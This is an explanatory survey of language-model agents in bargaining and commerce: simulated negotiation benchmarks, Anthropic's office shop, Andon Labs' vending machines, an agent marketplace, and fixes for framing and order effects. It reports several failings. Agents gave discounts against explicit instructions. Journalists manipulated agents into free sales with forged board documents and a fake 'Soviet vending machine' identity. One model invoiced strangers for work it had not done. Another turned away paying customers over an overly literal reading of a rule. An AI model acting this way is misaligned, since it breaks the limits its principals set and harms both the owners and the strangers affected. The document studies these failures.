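When two language models bargain, a bad result for one may come from the other's behaviour. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) removed this problem by testing 13 models against a simulated counterparty with a hidden limit, urgency and bargaining style. A fixed formula with some random variation determines the counterparty's prices and whether it accepts an offer, and GPT-5.2 only puts those decisions into words. Every model faced the same 1,800 bargains.

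In 600 of the bargains, the limits left no price that both sides could accept. The counterparty never breaks its limit, so a deal could happen only if the tested model broke its own. Twelve models never reached a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus did in 0.17% of these bargains. This is the clearest test of whether an agent will agree at any price, and the models almost never made a deal they should have refused. GLM-5.1 sometimes went beyond its limit while haggling, but did not reach a deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) likewise scores respect for the limit separately from the surplus an agent captures.

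An agent can stay within its limit and still accept a worse deal than it could have got. The table covers the 1,200 negotiations where a deal was possible and counts a failure to agree as zero surplus.

| Buyer or seller | Deals reached | Average share of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
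| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% |
| Simple rule | 99.9% | 39% |

The simple rule moves 30% of the remaining distance towards its own limit with each offer. Doubao reached more deals than Claude Opus 4.6 but kept much less of the surplus, so how often an agent reaches a deal is a poor guide to how much its principal earns.

The researchers also compared counterparties whose messages revealed their bargaining style with similar ones whose messages didn't. All 13 models captured less surplus when the messages revealed the style, even though this information was useful. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, or from 90 cents to $6.30 per bargain if the limits were $100 apart. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining.

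Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that current models lose money because of how a counterparty talks. The messages were informative and a sensible agent should respond to them, so this isn't purely a framing effect, but the models responded in a way that lost them money. The loss shrank for all 11 models retested on products with real Amazon price histories, probably because a reference price gave them something better to rely on.

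To find other causes, Zhang and colleagues reran some models with more information. One version gave the model the correct probabilities for the counterparty's hidden traits, and another gave it the traits themselves. Suppose a model normally earns $60, but $63 with the probabilities and $84 with the traits, while a near-optimal strategy earns $90. Of the $30 shortfall, $3 comes from poor inference, $21 from remaining uncertainty about the traits, and $6 from the model's failure to act well on what it knows.

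| Model | Poor inference | Remaining uncertainty | Poor use of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini bargained badly even when it knew the other side's limit, so its main weakness was acting on information. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the reference strategy once it knew the traits, which explains its negative figure, but it had trouble choosing offers without that knowledge. Giving it the correct probabilities barely helped, so it seems to have had trouble using them to choose a good offer.

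These reruns separate poor inference from poor use of information, but they don't test whether irrelevant details change a model's valuation. To test that with the same simulator, an experimenter could describe the product in two equivalent ways, keep the counterparty's traits and random draws the same, and attribute any consistent difference in price to the wording.

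## Trials with real goods: an AI shop and an AI marketplace

Simulated counterparties allow clean comparisons, but they don't behave like customers who want a bargain. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed testing what they could get the agent to do.

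### A shop that gave discounts on request

The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent's instructions were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shop for an hourly fee and played the wholesaler.

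The shop lost money. The agent gave out many discount codes to employees who asked for them on Slack, and other customers used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. The agent also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. The cubes, which are heavy novelty items, had become popular after an employee asked for one as a joke, and the agent quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

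One employee asked why the shop offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. If a snack costs the shop $1.50 and sells for $2, that discount removes the whole profit. The agent agreed that the employee had made an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

### Eagerness to please or unstable valuations

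A shop can have a consistent reason to lower a price when a customer asks. Asking doesn't change what the item costs the shop, but it can be a sign that the customer may be about to walk away, and human shopkeepers give discounts for that reason. This can't explain a discount for nearly every customer.

Anthropic speculates that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. That could explain the discounts but not all of the losses. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. Accepting would have pleased the customer and earned $85. The agent also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that it was free from the neighbouring staff fridge. These look like failures of business judgement. The cubes sold at a loss because the agent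 hadn't looked up their cost. The discount codes may have returned because the shop's full history didn't fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once.

Customers in the trial could talk the agent into bad deals. But Anthropic doesn't report rerunning any request with only the wording changed, so the trial doesn't show that irrelevant details shifted the agent's valuation of a cube.

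A case from another shop comes closer to a money pump. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven agent-run vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, and they often gave discounts against explicit instructions. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. When a customer asked to buy credit for later, the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of these credits, and the agent agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

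The agent was selling credit at 2 cents on the dollar and accepting it back at full value. This is dangerous in the same way as selling a mug for less than one would pay to buy it, because nothing in the agent's reasoning would have stopped the customer from repeating the trade. Most of the loss was never realised. After someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent estimated that its orders would cost about $493,000 to fill, against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders, including one for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. The agent could evidently recognise a ruinous deal once somebody raised the subject, and Andon Labs reports that reminders of the profit goal often helped.

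### New models, procedures and a supervising agent

A December report with the same main title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the shop's second phase. Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed a great deal about the shop by then.

| Change | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | Better judgement than Sonnet 3.7 |
| Purchase costs always visible in the stock records | Fewer sales at a loss |
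| A web browser | Better comparison of suppliers |
| Payment links | Money collected before the agent orders an item |
| Required checks of price and delivery time | More realistic quotes |
| A supervising "CEO" agent | Financial targets and fewer concessions |
| A separate agent for custom merchandise | More attention to food and drinks |

The shop's weekly losses became rare, and it added machines in New York and London. But Anthropic acknowledges that the shop still couldn't reliably make a profit even on its most popular items.

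After the CEO agent arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. These drops overstate the improvement, because refunds tripled and store credits doubled. If an item costs the shop $6 and sells for $10, a 20% discount still leaves a $2 profit, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the item leaves a $6 loss. The CEO agent refused more than 100 requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started making money in spite of the CEO agent.

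Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes, which is plausible because they directly addressed the habit of quoting prices without research. But the changes overlapped, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. The customers, Anthropic's employees, had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so part of the fall in discounts may reflect fewer requests. Some tungsten cubes became profitable partly because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave them itself.

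### What customers could still obtain

The second-phase agents could still easily be talked into strange deals. An engineer asked the shop to set a price immediately for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. The CEO agent drafted a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the shop would pay the difference if the market price rose and collect it if the price fell. At $0.80, the top of the range the agent had found, the shop would owe $60. Neither agent identified a problem, and they dropped the plan only after another employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below their market value.

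The shop did worse when outsiders tested it. Wall Street Journal staff tried both setups for three weeks in late 2025, according to a report by Joanna Stern carried by To Vima. Claude Sonnet 3.7 at first kept to its rules, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One sent more than 140 messages and persuaded the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then declared a free-for-all. Another accused the agent of breaking an invented company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. The business was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

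Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO agent refused price cuts for a while. Then a reporter produced a forged company document and fake minutes of a board meeting that suspended all for-profit sales. The CEO agent gave in, and everything was free again.

These customers got their way by lying about who was in charge. If the documents had been genuine, the agents would have been right to obey, so the episode is better evidence of gullibility than of unstable valuations. It also shows that persistence can work, since a customer who is refused can just send another message. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that a full context window had made the agent lose track of its goals. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, which stress-tests its models, said that the shop's model had fewer safeguards than the Claude that Anthropic's customers use.

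### AI-run businesses in 2026

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the vending machine had led to AI-run stores and cafés within about a year. Most of them have struggled to find customers. In April, The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) described Andon Market as a shop with seemingly random stock, too many candles and no price tags. By September, it had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

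A Stockholm café run by a Gemini agent took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup costs. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed the agent's limited context window, which no longer held its earlier orders. The café was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

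The most recent trial tested some of the strongest public models. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 real online businesses, all of which lost money. Each of three models started five of them on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help allowed (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
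| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses exclude the cost of running the models. Advertising explains much of the difference in the results. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little. It also turned away paying customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business.

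An earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), went even worse. Seven models had $300 each and 72 hours, and earned nothing. They used about $2,800 worth of computing and spent $360 on purchases. The experimenters cancelled more than $12,000 in invoices that Qwen 3.8 had sent to strangers for work it had not done. A similar test, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, ended after 24 hours with a loss of $447 and no new revenue.

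Models do far better in a simulated shop. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finishes a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average balance of $15,514.70. But running a vending machine is a different task from inventing a business and finding its first customers in three days, so the contrast is weak evidence about bargaining.

The real businesses also provide little evidence about whether agents give in to customers, because they had hardly any customers. Their losses came mainly from advertising, unnecessary stock and computing costs. Faisal does mention that Gemini 4 Neon readily promised customers things it did not yet have, which suggests that the earlier eagerness to please may persist. No one has tested whether Claude Fable 5.2 would hold its prices against a newsroom of determined journalists.

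### A marketplace where agents traded for their owners

A second Anthropic trial focused on bargaining and used agents for both buyers and sellers. *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, describes a week-long classified-ads market held in December 2025. Anthropic again tested its own models on its own staff, this time 69 volunteers with $100 each. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting the volunteers.

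Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants exchanged goods only for the deals made in one all-Opus run, and they didn't know which run was real until after a survey. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods such as a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

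To compare prices for the same goods, Anthropic fitted a regression to all 782 deals from the four runs:

price = a × (Opus sells) + b × (Opus buys) + item effect + run effect + error

"Opus sells" is 1 if the seller's agent used Opus and 0 if it used Haiku, and "Opus buys" works the same way for the buyer. The item effect removes lasting differences between items, such as a snowboard and a paperback. The estimate for a was $2.68 and for b −$2.45, so an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought it for $2.45 less. Each gap is roughly an eighth of the average price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each in the mixed runs.

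Prices for single items varied more. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 and settled for $35. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. In Opus's bike sale, the buyer's agent had said it could spend up to $100. The seller asked $75, the buyer offered $55, and they split the difference, a habit Bianchi and colleagues had also seen in GPT-4.

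The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice what the regression attributes to the buyer's model, so the two groups of deals probably involved different goods. The regression also has a weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges: the models were assigned at random, but the deals that took place were not. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the estimates may overstate its skill at haggling.

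As in the laboratory matches between models, these gaps don't show that the weaker agent, Haiku, was inconsistent, because it may have asked for too little every time.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less. Participants chose their own instructions, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of models. Prompts did affect results in Vaccaro and Curhan's much larger competition.

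### Losses that the principal does not notice

Haiku's users showed little sign of knowing they had done worse. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

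This is less conclusive than it sounds. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If its ends stood for buyer and seller, a Haiku agent's deals would still have averaged about 4 if it sold for too little and paid too much. The participants were also trading with colleagues and spending money from their employer, and one had asked for an agent that wouldn't come across as a haggler. They may have cared less about a few dollars than ordinary customers would.

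The losses would be hard to notice. In the real run, participants sold and bought an average of 2.7 items each. At that rate, the estimated price gaps would cost a Haiku user about $14, apart from any deals the agent missed. Someone who sells a bike for $38 cannot know that another agent would have got $65. Project Deal's participants had more information than an ordinary user, because the survey showed them their results from all four runs.

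An agent's bad trades get fixed only if somebody notices the loss and can act on it. The company running the office shop could see the balance falling and, because it had also developed the model, could change the prompt, the tools and the model itself. A user who doesn't know that an agent sold too cheaply has no reason to complain, switch to another agent or pay for a better model, so the developer loses no business. The person who bought the bike for $38 is also unlikely to point out the low price. Asking the agent may not help, since buyer agents in Takenami and colleagues' negotiations reported nearly the same satisfaction after paying inflated prices.

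Omohundro's comparison with evolution suggests a way around this, because competition can remove a weakness that nobody has identified. A company whose agents overpay on every order may lose business to its rivals without learning why. But this pressure works slowly and has little effect on someone who sells one bike. Large buyers can also find the problem more easily, by randomly assigning two models to thousands of similar purchases and comparing the average prices. Some users might notice the gap and still keep the weaker agent if it saves more in running costs than it loses in trades.

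## How the inconsistencies are corrected, and by whom

A firm that finds its agent losing money can retrain the model if it has access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Otherwise, the firm can only change what the model reads or which decisions the model makes.

### Training a chosen preference into a model

Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from their portfolio tests, to show that a principal doesn't have to accept a model's default attitude to risk. Their measure of risk aversion, β, was about 0.0091 for the original model. They chose two lower targets, 0.0045 and 0.0001, the second close to ignoring risk.

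For each pair of portfolios, the target β implies how strongly the model should favour A over B:

ln(odds of A over B) = κ × [(μ_A − μ_B) − β × (R_A − R_B)]

μ is a portfolio's expected return in percent, R is its squared standard deviation plus its squared expected return, and κ sets how decisive the model should be. Training adjusts the weights to bring the model's actual log odds closer to this figure. Consider again the choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 35%. By the fitted formulas, the original model takes the risky portfolio 46% of the time. The version trained towards 0.0045 takes it 72% of the time, and the version trained towards 0.0001 almost always.

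The retrained models' measured β values were 0.00456 and 0.000087. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both lie just outside the intervals calculated from the standard errors they report. The misses are too small to matter in practice, since each shifts the comparison in the example by less than a tenth of a percentage point of return.

Their first attempts trained mainly for the risk attitude and made the models more sensitive to an irrelevant third option. They then added penalties for favouring one of two identical portfolios, for changing a preference when the portfolios were reordered, for letting a plainly worse third portfolio affect the choice between the other two, and for circular preferences. The table gives the scores, where 1 is perfect.

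| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Identical options | Transitivity | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| First attempt, target 0.0045 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.587 |
| First attempt, target 0.0001 | 0.606 | 1.000 | 0.355 |
| With penalties, target 0.0045 | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.800 |
| With penalties, target 0.0001 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

The penalties may not explain all of the improvement at the lower target, because the researchers also changed κ, which strongly affected the last score. The fall from 0.920 to 0.800 at the higher target is misleading, because the index gives decisive models lower scores and the retrained models are about 20 times as decisive as the original. Judging by the average scores, the third portfolio shifted the original model's preferences about as much as a change of 4 percentage points in expected return would, compared with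 about 0.6 points for the retrained model at the higher target and 0.1 at the lower. Retraining did have a side effect at the higher target, where the model had circular preferences in 5 of the 120 sets of portfolios that could reveal them.

Buchanan and Foster tested the retrained models on pairs of portfolios kept out of training, so the models had not simply memorised answers. But these pairs had the same format as the training pairs, and their returns and risks lay within the same range. Before retraining, presenting the options as a compact list had cut Llama's β from 0.0091 to 0.00015, almost as large a change as retraining produced. The researchers did not repeat their rewording tests on the retrained models, so the trained attitude might not hold in a different layout. They also did not test whether it carries over from portfolios to other goods.

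The two training runs took 0.9 and 2.5 hours, so this repair is practical for a firm that runs an open model. The method needs direct access to the model's scores and weights, which customers of a closed model don't have.

### Putting the odds into a standard form

Anyone can change the text that a model reads. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording in October, using 240 invented decisions about health, finance, careers and consumer rights. One wording gave the chance of a good outcome, such as 60%, and another gave the 40% chance of not getting it. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

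The answer differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases overall, with rates from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. It switched directly between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, which could lead a shopping agent to drop a product instead of looking further into it.

The fix was to state both probabilities in the same form, regardless of which one the original text gave. For example, "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" would both become "90% of buyers keep it and 10% return it". The researchers tested this with three models on 32 of the decisions, reworded to sound conversational.

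| Prompt | Answers that differed between wordings |
|---|---|
| No repair | 34.2% |
| Instruction to work out both probabilities and rely on them | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities stated in a standard form | 6.7% |

Repeating a prompt word for word produced different answers 7.1% of the time, so the standard form left no more variation than ordinary randomness produces. The standard form also worked much better than telling the models to do the conversion themselves.

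The size of the improvement is not very surprising, because the two versions differ little once both state the odds in the same way. The model itself hasn't changed and would still react to the wording of the next unconverted sentence. The method also needs numbers, so a buyer's software could convert a return rate but not "our best-selling model", which has no standard form. Zhang and colleagues also warn that consistent advice can still be bad, and most of their decisions had no correct answer against which to check the models.

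### Asking in both orders

A user can cancel an order effect by asking the same question twice with the options swapped. Buchanan and Foster did this to measure preferences, using the formula:

corrected preference = ½ × (first option's lead in the original order − first option's lead in the swapped order)

The "lead" is the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses the first option over the second. For example, a model might prefer X to Y by 0.6 on this scale and add 1.4, about the premium found for Qwen3 14B, to whichever option comes first.

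| Order | First option's lead | How often the model picks X |
|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0 | 88% |
| Y, then X | −0.6 + 1.4 = 0.8 | 31% |

The model's preference for X without the premium is half the difference between 2.0 and 0.8, or 0.6, which means it would pick X 65% of the time. A user of a closed model who sees only the choices can instead average the two percentages to get 60%, which understates the preference but still favours X.

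The cancellation works only if appearing first adds the same amount in both orders. In practice, this premium varies from one pair of options to the next. For Qwen3 8B, it was 0.30 on one set of portfolio pairs and −0.97 on another. Subtracting one average premium everywhere could therefore make some choices worse.

For a shopping agent, the main drawback is the extra runs. With eight products, rotating the list until each product has appeared once in every position takes eight runs instead of one. The user's software also has to control the order, which is easy with a plain list but harder with a screenshot of a shop's page. When offers arrive one at a time, the software would have to hold the early ones until the rest arrived.

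### Taking the price decision out of the model

A firm can also let a model talk to the other side while fixed rules set the price. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, April 2026) presents such a system for freight brokers, who hire carriers to move goods. A formula computes every offer, and a language model, if the firm uses one, only puts the offer into words.

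The firm's pricing software supplies a floor, a target and a maximum. In round t of at most T rounds, the broker offers:

offer = floor + (t ÷ T)^(1/k) × (target − floor)

k is 3 divided by the gap between target and floor, measured as a percentage of the floor. Suppose the floor is $2,000 and there are ten rounds. If the target is $2,020, the gap is 1%, k is 3, and the broker has already reached $2,016 by round five. If the target is $2,120, the gap is 6%, k is 0.5, and the round-five offer is only $2,030. The broker thus concedes quickly when there is little to save and holds out when there is more. If the target changes during the negotiation, the system continues from its last offer and never lowers it. The broker accepts once the carrier asks for no more than the broker's own next offer.

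The formula doesn't use the carrier's opening price, so a carrier that opens at $2,500 gets the same series of offers as one that opens at $2,300. The carrier's messages can't change the offers either, whether they contain friendly talk or a forged instruction.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that set its own prices. Both negotiated over invented loads with the same five kinds of scripted carrier. Savings are the gap between the maximum price and the agreed price, as a share of the range from floor to maximum.

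| Who sets the offers | Deals reached | Savings when a deal was reached | Lowered offers per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 64.4% | 69.0% | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.6% | 64.2% | 2.64 |

The difference in deals could be due to chance. If a failed negotiation counts as zero savings, both brokers save about 44% on average. The formula's advantage is mainly that it is more predictable. Part of that advantage comes from the test's design, because the prompt didn't tell the model to avoid lowering its offers.

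Ignoring the other side's numbers can also lose deals. One kind of scripted carrier opened near the top of the range, made one large concession and then barely moved. The formula reached a deal with this carrier 24.4% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the model. A buyer that needs the goods moved may prefer overpaying to having no deal.

In a further test, Nguyen and colleagues used language models as the carriers, and 75.8% of negotiations using the formula ended in a deal. The broker sent template messages, so the test doesn't show whether a model writing the messages would keep the firm's limit secret.

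This repair keeps the model's inconsistency from costing money but doesn't correct it. The model may still value a haul more highly after seeing a high quote. If a firm let the model choose the target price after reading the carrier's opening offer, that offer would anchor the target. The system also depends on reliable price estimates from elsewhere, which a freight broker has but the buyer of a used bicycle usually doesn't. Project Vend's second phase applied the same idea more loosely, requiring price checks but still letting the model set the price.

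### Repairs that backfire

The easiest way to correct these inconsistencies is to instruct the agent to avoid them. Warnings about anchors and instructions to ignore position only partly worked in the experiments described earlier, and some other instructions have done harm.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models from 2023 and 2024 on classic questions from psychology. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised rational answers by 4.3% on questions about preferences. On three questions based on prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help further. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, cut rational answers by about 29%. The researchers attribute the drop to too much information. The models may also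 have used the summary as a guide to answering, since it explains in detail what people usually choose.

In *Framing Matters* (May 2026), Hwang, Kim and colleagues reported a larger failure. They rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to stress a particular value, a short or long time horizon, or vivid details. The table shows how often three small models changed their decisions.

| Model | No repair | Told to judge objectively | Internal steering |
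|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

Asking the models to reason first also made their decisions differ more often between framings, at rates close to 50%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that such prompts amplify framing, but with two options, unrelated answers would also differ about half the time. The instruction may therefore have made the decisions more random without making the models any more responsive to the framing.

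The steering method prompts the model to rely on its core values and also changes its internal activity, adding a pattern taken from the model's own description of its values and removing the patterns that vivid or urgent wording usually produces. Only a developer or someone running an open model can make these internal changes. None of the test dilemmas involved trade, and some rewritten versions changed more than the wording. In one, a post with "harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", so keeping the same decision isn't clearly an improvement.

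Asking for an explanation also increased order effects in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test. For each model, dividing the premium for being listed first by the effect of one percentage point of expected return converts that premium into percentage points of return.

| Model | Direct answer | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
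| Ministral 3 8B | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0 point | −1.9 points |

Three models favoured the first option more strongly, and Qwen3 switched to favouring the second. These are small models that were asked to explain themselves, so the result is weak evidence about large models trained to reason.

### Losses as a training signal

Omohundro expected inconsistencies to be corrected because they lead to losses. *Revealed Rationality* proposes that developers use these losses in training, without waiting for anyone to exploit the model. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%, and will buy bets at those prices. A bettor sells it one ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The model pays $1.10 and gets back $1, so it loses 10 cents whatever the weather. A developer can calculate the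 largest certain loss of this kind from the model's answers alone and train the model to reduce it.

The proposal extends to choices among baskets of goods, but the money pump index is a less convenient training signal for these choices because it can jump when a basket changes only slightly.

The closest evidence on a commercial developer's aims concerns Jev, TypeSafe AI's model that returns probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe AI trains these probabilities to be calibrated, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is useful in a decision model, but it applies to groups of answers and doesn't prevent an irrelevant detail from changing a single answer.

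Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found that Jev's answers change in this way. They told it the sum of two dice, then asked it to sentence a shoplifter to between three and nine months. Unlike an opening price, a dice roll carries no information about the right answer. The average sentence was still 6.34 months after a 2 and 6.81 after a 12. The effect was small compared with people's. Jev's sentence was 0.30 months longer after a 9 than after a 3, while the difference for legal professionals in an earlier experiment was about 2.5 months.

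The order of the options mattered more. In one choice between two safety programmes, Jev picked the one that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time in one order and 65.6% in the other.

Jev's results also show that a developer who checks only a textbook problem can overestimate how complete a repair is. One famous problem tests the rule that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. Jev answered it correctly all 500 times but got an adapted version wrong all 500 times. When Imperatrice and colleagues then tried 30 problems of this type, Jev broke the rule in 54% of its answers.

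None of these researchers cites a developer that says it aims to train away framing, anchoring or order effects in trade. Some developers may have such aims, since the researchers did not survey system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's training and tests. Buchanan and Foster did train a small open model directly against order effects, but they are academics. Nguyen and colleagues used a formula because of running costs, unpredictable prices and the risk that a carrier's message could hijack the model. Resistance to high opening prices was a by-product.

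### Improvement as a by-product

General training sometimes makes models more consistent even when it doesn't target consistency. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training made models' choices among gambles more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training models on the outcomes of forecasts also reduced contradictions among their predictions.

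But more advanced models are not always more consistent. On the six questions about preferences in Bini and colleagues' study, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, the newer Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, the more advanced models did better. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human. All these models predate the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

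Newer models were also inconsistent in Zhang and colleagues' tests. GPT-5 changed its advice with the wording in 33.4% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6%, compared with 29.2% for the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The limit on output length may have cut short GPT-5's and Gemini's reasoning. In the smaller conversational test, Gemini's rate was only 14.1%.

One explanation for the pattern is that training rewards correct answers. A model that lets wording sway its arithmetic or forecasts gets some of them wrong, so training corrects the habit. When a choice is a matter of taste, either answer is acceptable on its own, so training that scores one answer at a time never penalises a model for changing its choice when the wording changes. If this is right, general progress in models should improve consistency more when an agent compares identical items at different prices than when it chooses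 between two different lamps.

The studies also contain no case of an agent finding and correcting its own inconsistency unprompted. The closest case is the vending agent that cancelled its ruinous Happy Hour orders, but it did so only after someone questioned the sale. Omohundro's argument concerns systems that can inspect and alter themselves. An ordinary shopping agent can't change its own weights, and if it keeps no record of earlier sessions, it can't compare its two contradictory choices. It could still write itself a rule to check every list in both orders, but people wrote the rules in all of these experiments.
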